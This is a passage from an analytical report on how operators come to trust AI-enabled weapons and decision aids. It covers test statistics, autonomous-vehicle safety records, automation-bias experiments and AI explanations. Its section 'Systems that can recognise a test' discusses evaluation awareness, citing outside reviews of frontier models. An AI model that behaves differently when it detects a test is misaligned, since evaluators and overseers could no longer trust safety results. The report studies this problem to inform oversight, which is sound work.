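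Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, measure calibration by adding up the rewards a team could have gained by following the right opinion in each case, then subtracting what it did gain. They treat the difference as the loss from misplaced trust. They then trained an algorithm on past cases to choose when to accept the human's opinion and when to accept the AI's. On three existing datasets, decisions that followed its advice gained 10 to 38 percent more reward than the original teams had. This suggests that operators could learn some of when to rely on a system from shared records, instead of each having to learn it from scratch. But Henrique and Santos did not show the advice to anyone making real decisions. The algorithm also needs past cases with known outcomes, and an operator would have to decide how far to trust it.

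### What a clean record proves

If a weapon's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p, a tester needs enough flawless trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent, or about 3/p. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 flawless trials, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. If one trial fails, the second figure rises to about 4,700.

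Combat records are tiny by this standard. Even if all 11 of Patriot's engagements in 2003 had been flawless, they would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 24 percent. Showing that Patriot wrongly shot down fewer than one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties would have required about 60,000 sorties without such an accident, more than the coalition flew in the whole war.

The officer in the illustration started relying on a perfect system after 15 encounters. Those encounters show the failure rate is below about 18 percent, which might be good enough for software that sorts photographs for someone else to check. But the officer has 0.5 percent of the evidence needed for a weapon that must not fail more than once in 1,000 uses.

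Trust can also grow more slowly than the evidence justifies. The same officer would need 490 flawless encounters to reach a trust of 0.99, more than the 299 that statisticians would ask for to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. The danger comes when people start to rely on a weapon at a level of trust that has little to do with the failure rate the job can tolerate.

A better weapon gets through this kind of testing faster because it is less likely to fail during the trials. A weapon that fails once in 2,000 uses has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure, while one that fails once in 100,000 has a 97 percent chance. Both still have to complete all 2,995 trials. This kind of testing therefore also has a minimum length, but it depends on how safe the weapon has to be, and an endorsement cannot reduce it.

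### Self-driving cars as a test of the arithmetic

In the best-known use of this argument, the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that their benchmark for human drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers.

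Cars only modestly safer than human drivers would need far more test miles, because they would also kill people and the difference would be hard to detect. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) puts RAND's estimate for a 20 percent improvement at 5 billion miles. It also argues that the bell curve RAND and others used is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a different method for records of zero to ten fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety before they went on sale, because the fleets of the time would have taken tens or hundreds of years to cover the distance. Paddock said in a statement published by Automotive Fleet that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

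By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is almost exactly the distance in the simplest version of the calculation, yet the company says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its evidence on more common events is much stronger. Compared with human drivers on similar streets, it reports 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death (about three, where human drivers would have had about 58).

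Waymo's explanation of its statistics gives the best argument that better performance shortens the time needed. The bigger the gap between two crash rates, the sooner it becomes statistically significant. By RAND's figures, cars that are 20 percent safer than human drivers would need to drive about 18 times as many miles as cars that never kill anyone to show that they are safer.

But Waymo built most of this record by carrying paying passengers, after deciding that the cars were safe enough. Armies have no comparable way to collect the evidence cheaply.

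The record also applies only to the conditions in which the cars have driven. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Waymo's cities get little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. Safety engineers saw this problem as soon as the RAND report came out. One of them calculated that a million miles would be enough to compare overall crash rates. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* that this held only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers face.

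### Ways to need fewer live trials

Simulation can provide thousands of trials without waiting for a war. A million flawless simulated engagements would show that failures from causes the simulator can reproduce happen fewer than about three times per million engagements. Suppose the simulator leaves out interference between radars, and that interference causes a failure in one real engagement out of 200. The true failure rate is then at least 1 in 200, however many simulated trials the weapon passes. Runs that engineers used to train the software don't count as trials, because the software could do well on them and still fail in situations it wasn't trained on.

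Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software would prevent many human errors, but the simulations could not reveal crashes that only software would cause, because they included only crashes that people had already had.

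A force can also pool the experience of many units. A hundred ships with 30 engagements each would supply 3,000 trials, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if none failed. Pooling might even remove the floor on trust. If a captain gave a report from another ship a tenth of the weight of personal experience, 150 good reports would count as much as 15 encounters. Guo and Yang's participants had only their own experience to go on, so experiments would need to test whether captains would give such reports even that much weight.

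Pooling assumes that the ships run the same software in similar conditions and that their failures are independent. Waymo's results vary by city, with 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles, so the overall figure of 82 percent overstates the reduction in Los Angeles. Identical copies of a program also share their faults, so 100 ships may all fail at once if they meet the same unusual situation.

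Evidence about an earlier version can replace some of the trials of a new one. If the old version had 2,000 flawless trials and they counted in full, the new version would need only 995 more to reach 2,995. If each counted for half, it would need 1,995. The starting belief, a, has the same role in Guo and Yang's model, except that a person can hold a belief for no good reason. How much the old trials should count cannot be determined statistically, so engineers have to argue it from what they changed. With a large neural network, they may struggle to say what a round of retraining changed.

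The last option is to prove mathematically that the software obeys a rule. A proof covers every case that the rule mentions, so it needs no trials, and it suits simple properties, such as a launcher never firing while its safety control is on. But it relies on assumptions about the hardware and how people will use it. A proof that Patriot's clock stayed accurate for a few hours would not have prevented the failure at Dhahran, where the system had been running for much longer. Nobody can precisely define a hostile aircraft in terms of radar signals, so proof can do little to verify the judgements that commanders worry about most.

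### Updates and enemies

These methods all use past trials to predict future behaviour, but each software update makes earlier trials weaker evidence. If a force collects 100 trials a month and replaces the software every month, each version gets only 100 trials. Even if all 100 succeed, they show only that the version's failure rate is below about 3 percent. Rapid improvement in AI can therefore leave a force with better weapons but less direct evidence about each one.

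Waymo handles this problem by combining the miles driven on all its software releases into one record, because splitting them by release would leave too few to analyse. It uses separate tests to decide whether to approve each new release, and later uses the combined miles to check whether that approval process works. This is a sensible way to get evidence that still applies after an update, but it assumes that a process which worked for past changes will also catch the faults in the next one. That is less likely when the change is large.

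Users may be slow to notice an update that makes a system less reliable. Suppose the officer in the illustration has had 1,000 encounters with a system that is 99 percent reliable, and an update then cuts its reliability to 80 percent. Guo and Yang's formula counts an old success as much as a new one, so the officer's trust would fall below 0.9 only after about 275 more encounters, 55 of them failures. Real people would probably react faster. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assumed a machine's ability stays constant, and they leave machines whose ability changes to later research.

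An enemy can make old trials irrelevant even if the software hasn't changed. Other drivers don't search for the one situation in 1,000 that confuses a self-driving car, but an opposing force has every reason to look for the situation that confuses a weapon and create it as often as possible. A weapon that failed once in 1,000 trials might then fail most of the time. A commander would want to know how hard such weaknesses are to find and how fast the developers can fix them, and a count of successful trials is poor evidence of either.

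### Systems that can recognise a test

The 3/p rule also assumes that a system behaves in a trial as it would in use. Developers of general-purpose AI models can no longer assume this. A model may pick up clues that it is being tested and act differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, warned that evaluation awareness could weaken the results of tests for bad behaviour.

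Models' awareness of being tested has already spoiled at least one outside test. In January 2026 the testing group Apollo Research examined early versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes this account from the document that Anthropic published with the model. When choosing case studies for one of its own audits, Anthropic left out cases where a model mentioned the test, but wrote that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of test awareness.

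Suppose a system recognises nine out of ten trials as tests and never fails in those. Only the remaining trials provide evidence about its failure rate, so 2,995 flawless trials count as about 300, and they rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the system recognises every trial, they rule out nothing. Testers can't correct the count because they don't know how often a system recognises a trial, and a more capable system may well do so more often.

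Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' intentions is low, but lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk is low, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

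This problem matters for the AI agents and decision-support systems that armed forces are now building on general-purpose models. It does not affect a conventional missile-defence computer, which follows the same rules on a test range as in combat. For the newer systems, evidence from real operations is more trustworthy than test results, because a model in real use is less likely to behave as if it were being tested. But a peacetime exercise differs from a war in many ways that a capable model could detect, so an army that fields such a system in stages cannot be sure that it will behave in war as it did in peacetime.

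Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of safeguards or training. A commander could likewise trust a limited system because it could do little damage even if it behaved badly, but that reasoning gets weaker as the AI becomes more capable.

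## Laboratory experiments on relying too much and too little

Nobody in Guo and Yang's experiment used a system more than 90 percent reliable, so their model can't show how people treat a machine that is almost always right. Other experimenters have studied this more directly by setting an aid's accuracy, planting errors in its advice and counting how many people follow the wrong advice, which nobody can do with a missile battery in a war.

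### Accurate aids and inattentive users

Lyell and Coiera's *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), a review of research that predates today's AI models, reports that constantly accurate aids lead to more automation-bias errors. The usual explanation is that checking takes effort, so people check less when they almost never find a mistake.

Psychologists call this complacency. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduces a scale for measuring how prone people are to it, researchers have observed complacency in experts as well as novices. The paper also describes an experiment in which people caught more of a machine's failures when it was less reliable. Even with the least reliable machine, they caught fewer than people who did the job by hand.

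Lyell and Coiera found these errors even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. They suggest that the mental load of the decision matters more than doing several tasks at once. Deciding whether a radar track is hostile is a task of this kind. But the research was patchy, and few of the studies tested whether people made significantly more errors with the aid than a control group did.

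Later results are mixed. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment in which people trusted the more reliable aid more, decided faster with it and accepted more of its correct advice. They were no worse at rejecting its wrong advice. The researchers noted that this improvement in reliance without a loss of vigilance was contrary to earlier findings.

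A better aid can leave fewer mistakes uncorrected even when its operators become less vigilant. Suppose an aid labels 1,000 aircraft. At 90 percent accuracy it makes 100 mistakes, and if operators catch half of them, 50 get through. At 99 percent it makes 10, so only 10 get through even if operators catch none. A small improvement in accuracy is more likely to increase the number of uncorrected mistakes. At 80 percent accuracy the aid makes 200 mistakes, and if operators catch half, 100 get through. If accuracy rises to 85 percent and operators then catch only a fifth of the 150 mistakes, 120 get through.

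In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found a case where better AI made the combined result of human and AI worse. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés, more often picked the recommended candidate automatically, and judged applications less accurately. Those with the worse AI learned to work with it better. If officers behave the same way, they might learn more about when to overrule a weapon from a mediocre early version than from a polished later one.

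Seeing a system make errors can also lead people to rely on it too little. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes earlier research in which people underestimated the reliability of imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless and react strongly when they aren't. Greater accuracy should reduce this problem, since users see fewer errors. For the same reason, it can make people willing to rely on a system sooner but less ready for its remaining mistakes.

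People's first impressions of an aid may also persist after its reliability changes. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, a 2025 experiment, participants learned immediately how well they had done with an aid whose reliability changed over time. Their trust reflected the aid's initial reliability and did not follow the later changes. If an army improves a weapon that performed poorly at first, its crews may still judge it by the first version.

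### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Few of these experiments involved anything military. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly military aircraft from hostile ones by features such as the shape of the tail. Each person practised on five images with feedback and then identified ten more. They had seven or ten seconds per image, and part of each aircraft was hidden.

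In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst and whether its advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of switching answers after AI advice. The chance was 25 percent for people with moderate scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this view, complete beginners are wary of AI, people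 with slight knowledge trust it too much, and people who know more use it appropriately.

The curve only partly fits that explanation. If the 16 percent switching rate among the most knowledgeable people is about right, then beginners, at 20 percent, relied on AI slightly too much and were not averse to it. Switching is also a poor measure of over-reliance, because it includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. The researchers compared different people instead of teaching anyone about AI, so a soldier who takes a course on AI will not necessarily move along the curve.

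The AI's advice was right only about half the time by design, and participants got feedback only during practice, so they had to judge the AI by its description rather than its real performance. Calling an AI well tested made people just under two percentage points more likely to switch.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

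| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
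| Changed answer when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The main result is that cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. The study gives two pairs of rates because it uses two denominators. One pair, 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for civilians, is based on all the easier rounds with AI advice, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could make the error in them. The regression includes only the 870 rounds with wrong advice, which roughly doubles both rates, and it adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and beliefs about AI.

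The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret, because they appear to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had it. The researchers analysed 516, so they are unlikely to have dropped the rounds in which cadet and AI agreed. Both groups seem to have rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, but this may not show that reluctance is the bigger problem.

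If so, the rate could hardly have exceeded 50 percent in either group, and two groups with very different attitudes to AI could both have scored about 45 percent. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The study is therefore reasonable evidence about automation bias but offers little evidence about algorithm aversion.

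Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when it had undergone extensive testing, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human mattered little to the cadets. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, so the contrast between the groups is safer than the exact percentages.)

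A one-sentence description changed how far the cadets relied on the adviser, which counts against the premise that people learn when to rely on a weapon only by operating it. However, the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, and the cadets had no way of finding that out. A misleading test report would have changed the cadets' reliance just as quickly as an honest one. A test report can replace some operating experience if it is honest and the weapon's users believe it.

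Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain why cadets were misled less often, but they say they cannot prove it. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students. Only 45 percent of the cadets invited took part, in return for a small course bonus, and those who volunteered may have been more careful than the rest. ChatGPT also appeared between the two surveys, so the cadets had lived with modern AI for longer than the civilians when they answered. In the regression, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

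The task took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on it. Danger might make officers check more carefully, but time pressure and fear might also make them accept whatever is on the screen. Cadets in an introductory international relations course are also some years from commanding a weapon. Kahn and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with serving officers and sergeants.

### Checking less without relying more

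People can put in less effort because an AI is helping them and still fail to use its help. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) showed this with 1,501 Americans who each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw an AI model's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80 percent of statements rated at 80 percent were true. Participants could search the web, earned more for accurate answers and found out after each answer whether the statement was true.

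The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in July 2024. It would have been right 73.3 percent of the time by itself, and people who saw its estimates were right 73.5 percent of the time. The totals were similar because people did better than the AI when it was unsure, but would have done better by copying it when it was confident. When it rated a statement at 50 percent, which is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62 percent of the time.

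Participants also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided. A commander who looked only at how long an operator spent checking would have concluded that the operator trusted the system, even though the operator was still overruling it too often.

Agarwal and colleagues traced most of the problem to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements that participants called definitely true, 16 percent were false. They estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting undue doubt about the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. An overconfident officer might learn more from a record of their own mistakes than from further proof that the weapon works.

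Experienced officers may have a different problem. In an earlier study, Agarwal and other colleagues found that professional radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight but did not overrate themselves. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs misjudge their abilities and trust the advice. If commanders resemble radiologists, better evidence about the weapon would help them more than it helped the fact-checkers.

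Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how well people would do with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, if they responded to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, the model alone classified 86.4 percent of a sample of the statements correctly. People who saw its estimates would score 83.0 percent, compared with 74.1 percent for people who saw GPT-4o's on the same sample.

Better AI would thus improve the joint result by almost nine points, even if people learned nothing new about when to rely on it. But the joint result would be 0.8 points above what GPT-4o could do alone and 3.4 points below what GPT-5.6 Sol could do alone. So the gap between what a system can do and what its users get from it could widen as the system improves. These figures are calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and people might follow a model more readily if they knew how good it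 was.

One remedy is to stop asking people to decide when to rely on the AI. In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent only the uncertain ones to people. Accuracy rose from 72.3 to 74.9 percent without anyone having to learn anything first. An army could do something similar by letting software clear the obviously civilian aircraft and leaving the doubtful ones to the crew. It would need many past cases with known answers to check that the software's confidence was justified. It would also have to weigh the two kinds of error differently. For a fact-checker, calling a true statement false is no worse than the opposite mistake, but firing on an airliner and failing to fire on a missile have very different consequences.

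### Training against automation bias

A trial with doctors in Pakistan gives armies less reason than the West Point result does to give everyone a course on AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent did.

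The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations that half the doctors received. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for doctors who received sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors did not lower scores in the other three cases, the loss in the cases with errors was about twice as large.

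The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to flawed AI advice, but it cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. The trial also had no group that worked without AI. Doctors given flawed advice did not get the correct advice that the others received on the same cases, so some of the difference between the groups may come from missing that help rather than from being misled.

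Other medical research suggests that the problem is hard to correct through training. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which people missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert, and also acted on wrong alerts. The paper adds that the remedies tested so far, including encouraging people to check the software's advice, have had little success. However, people made far fewer mistakes when the software correctly flagged an error, so removing the aid would have done harm.

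Doctors may also be unable to tell that they need to check. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI they felt more confident and less burdened, even when they had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. An officer's report of feeling comfortable with a system is therefore weak evidence that the officer knows when to rely on it.

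Trainees may need practice with a system that fails often, in the ways the real one is most likely to fail, rather than courses about AI in general. Hawley's team got good results with one Patriot unit by having it practise repeatedly on hard cases, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters improved when their AI was visibly fallible. An instructor can plant more errors in an afternoon than a good weapon would make in a year, so this practice need not wait for operations. It is unclear whether the habit of checking would survive months of routine duty with a system that hardly ever fails.

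### Learning when results come late

Even though the fact-checkers learned the truth after each of the 30 statements, practice made them faster but hardly more accurate. Commanders often don't find out until much later whether the system identified a target correctly, and sometimes they never do.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a mild version of this problem with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. Twenty-six people played a game in which each side tries to protect its own aircraft carrier and damage the other's. Each player had five aircraft to send out over seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, and another how many to use for attack. Players could see the running score and the state of the battle during the game, but they saw the final score only at the end.

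Neither adviser was always right, so players did best if they worked out when to overrule them. The timing of the defence mattered most. Players scored highest when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to send them immediately and all together. After a bad game, players often kept the same approach to defence and delayed their attack instead, although the timing of the attack had less effect on the score and hadn't caused the bad result. Heavy losses also made them more cautious overall.

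The same could happen to a commander with several AI systems. If a strike fails after one program identified the target and another chose the route, the commander may restrict the wrong program and keep relying on the faulty one. More experience would then change the commander's trust without making it better calibrated.

The experiment is too small and too complicated to prove that delay was the cause. Every player got the score at the same point, so there was no comparison group with quicker feedback. Having two advisers could have caused the confusion by itself. Parakh and Feigh also identified the best strategy from players' scores, and did not analyse what players said about their reasons. The players had six games in about an hour, and might have worked out the right lesson if they had played many more.

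When people don't learn the outcomes, the effect on their trust depends on what they assume the outcomes were. The officer in the earlier illustration needs 15 flawless encounters before relying on a perfect system. If the officer learns the outcome of only one encounter in five and ignores the rest, the wait rises to 75 encounters. Better reporting of results could shorten that wait, but better software cannot, because the system is already perfect.

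An officer who assumes that a system succeeded unless told otherwise may instead trust it too much. If the system is 85 percent reliable and the officer learns of every failure, the officer never reaches the required level of trust. If the officer learns of only one failure in five, the system appears to be 97 percent reliable, and the officer starts relying on it after about 21 encounters. Missing feedback can therefore make the trust lag look short by hiding failures that would justify caution.

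Feedback also depends on what the commander decides. A force may inspect a target it has struck, but it seldom learns whether a target it rejected was genuine. A commander who accepts an AI's recommendations may therefore discover the system's errors, while one who wrongly rejects them gets little evidence of the mistake. People in the fact-checking experiment did not have this problem, because they saw the right answer whatever they chose.

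### What an hour in a laboratory can show about years

None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure a trust lag. The median fact-checker finished in 44 minutes, and the doctors had 75 minutes. Much of the delay in armies comes from certification, postings and the rarity of combat, which no laboratory reproduces. But experimenters can count encounters instead of months, which is enough to test the assumption that users need about as much experience to trust an excellent weapon as a mediocre one.

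Such a test would randomly assign officers aids that differed only in accuracy, each less accurate in some conditions. The experimenter would then count how many encounters the officers needed before they relied on the aid less in those conditions. None of the experiments described here did this. Dell'Acqua's came closest, because he randomly assigned AI of different quality and found that users of the worse AI learned to work with it better than users of the better AI did with theirs.

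Very accurate systems are the hardest to study in laboratory experiments. At one label a minute, an aid that errs once in 1,000 labels would make one mistake in nearly 17 hours, so experimenters plant far more errors. Half the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, as were half the recommendations for one group of doctors. People who meet that many errors have more reason to stay alert than the crew of a nearly perfect weapon, so these experiments may underestimate how often such a crew would miss a mistake. A better estimate would require watching the same people use the same system for months.

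## Whether explanations help people trust AI correctly and sooner

An explanation here means any information that helps a user judge whether a system's output is right. If the ship's software from the earlier examples labels an approaching aircraft as hostile, the officer on watch could get several kinds of explanation.

| Kind of explanation | What the officer might see |
|---|---|
| Highlighted evidence | Speed and heading, marked as the data that counted most towards the label |
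| Counterfactual | "Above 20,000 feet, the label would have been harmless" |
| Similar cases | Three earlier aircraft that got the same label |
| Stated confidence | "83% hostile" |
| Written rationale | A paragraph arguing that the aircraft is hostile |
| Account of failures | A note that the software often mistakes airliners for attackers near the coast |

### Why an explanation could save time

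The software is right 85 percent of the time near the coast. An officer who learns only from outcomes needs 19 coastal encounters to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error. If one aircraft in ten is near the coast, that takes about 190 encounters in all, and a single error would hardly prove that the coast was the problem. With the note about airliners, the officer learns of this weakness on the first day. Highlighted evidence might reveal it almost as fast if it showed that the software was ignoring a well-known airline route.

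This argument assumes the officer knows enough to judge the reasons. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* that people struggle to check an opaque prediction against their own knowledge of the subject.

Some of the best support comes from *Knowing (Not) to Know*, which describes two experiments in which experts made repeated predictions and could hand any of them to an AI. Some first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic. They became better at judging their own ability, so they handed over tasks more often and with better results. This benefit could matter because overconfidence was the main problem for Agarwal's fact-checkers. But deciding which tasks to hand over is different from noticing when the AI is wrong.

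Military researchers sometimes assume that explanations help. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated an officer and an AI system planning a strike together. They built into their model a loop in which better explanations make both the officer and the AI learn faster, so the results can't show whether real officers would learn faster.

### What a fair test would count

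Suppose the software labels 100 aircraft as hostile or harmless and gets 90 right. Without explanations, an operator accepts 70 of the correct labels and 5 of the wrong ones, making 25 mistakes. With explanations, the operator accepts 80 correct labels and 8 wrong ones, making 18 mistakes. Accuracy rises from 75 to 82 percent, but the operator catches only two of the software's ten errors instead of five. The operator now accepts more labels, both right and wrong, which raises accuracy whenever the software is usually right.

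A fair test would count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. To find out whether explanations save time, it would also have to count how many encounters people needed before both numbers fell.

Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to measure whether they rely on it correctly. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which 199 people chose substitute ingredients with an AI's help. Some got simple explanations. Others had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. People accepted wrong advice less often under these conditions than with explanations, but they preferred the systems with explanations and trusted them more.

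### Small average gains

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI). Adding an explanation to AI advice raised performance by 0.09 standard deviations over the advice alone, in a comparison covering 7,706 people. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations did better than about 54 percent of the people without them. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. In those with the highest risk, it was 0.28. Explanations that highlighted evidence, gave counterfactuals or showed similar cases did not differ significantly in their effect.

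Advice with explanations beat no advice by 0.52, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself. Because Haag measured the share of correct decisions, even the small gain from explanations could reflect people following the advice more often rather than judging it better.

Research on generative AI is more favourable to explanations, but it doesn't show that they help people judge when to trust an AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse results from 420 papers. Compared with working alone, people gained more from working with an AI when it explained itself, but anyone can beat their own unaided score by copying a good enough AI. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The finding about explanations is also exploratory, because studies that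 included them may have differed in other ways.

Explanations might do more good when people also find out whether the AI's advice was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 74 studies from an earlier review by Vaccaro's team, comparing each human-AI team with the better of the human and the AI alone. Teams that got explanations but no feedback on outcomes did 0.31 standard deviations worse than that benchmark. Teams that got both did 0.30 better, but this estimate comes from only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero.

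None of the 74 studies randomly varied feedback, but *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) did. Its 1,511 participants guessed whether couples who had met through speed dating would want to meet again, saw an AI's prediction, and could then revise their guess. Some also saw a chart of the factors behind the AI's predictions, some learned the true outcome after each case, and some got both.

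Feedback moved people towards the AI's predictions by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The charts had a smaller, unreliable effect and did not improve accuracy. Combining charts with feedback gave no extra benefit, contrary to what Berger and colleagues found. But the test made it hard for explanations to help, because only ten cases counted, the AI was right about 79 percent of the time, and a chart of what usually matters in dating gives little clue to which prediction is wrong.

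With feedback, the share of revisions that went beyond the AI's prediction rose from 8 to 21 percent, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3 to 7 percent. People reacted strongly to outcomes but did not become much more accurate.

These studies provide little evidence about speed. In the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues examined, a typical participant had one session of about 30 trials, without practice or feedback. Of the ten that gave feedback, only three tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time. Explanations could therefore halve the time people need to learn a system's limits without these studies detecting it.

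### When a rationale persuades

Before large language models, most experiments explained AI advice with charts, highlighted images or similar cases. A language model can instead write a fluent argument for whatever it recommends. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) tested such arguments in a real competition for health projects. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 entries. One group worked unaided, another saw GPT-4's recommendations to pass or fail each entry, and a third also saw its written reasons.

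*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that an AI's recommendations alone improved people's decisions about whether to keep or reject entries. Adding explanations made people follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. People became especially likely to accept advice to reject an entry, and they rejected more entries that an independent panel of experts would have kept. The researchers concluded that people were reading the AI's argument instead of checking the entry.

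The panel's opinion is an imperfect measure of merit, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Newer models would probably give better recommendations, but they also write more persuasively, so it's unclear whether the harm would shrink. An air defence crew made more compliant by a rationale could let through a missile labelled "harmless", or shoot down an airliner labelled "hostile" and kill its passengers.

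Visual explanations can mislead in a similar way. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps showing where the AI had found signs of disease. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, radiologists tended to see disease that wasn't there, perhaps because they concentrated on the highlighted areas. However, the overall differences between groups were not significant.

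### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can be sensible and still misdescribe how the system reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output.

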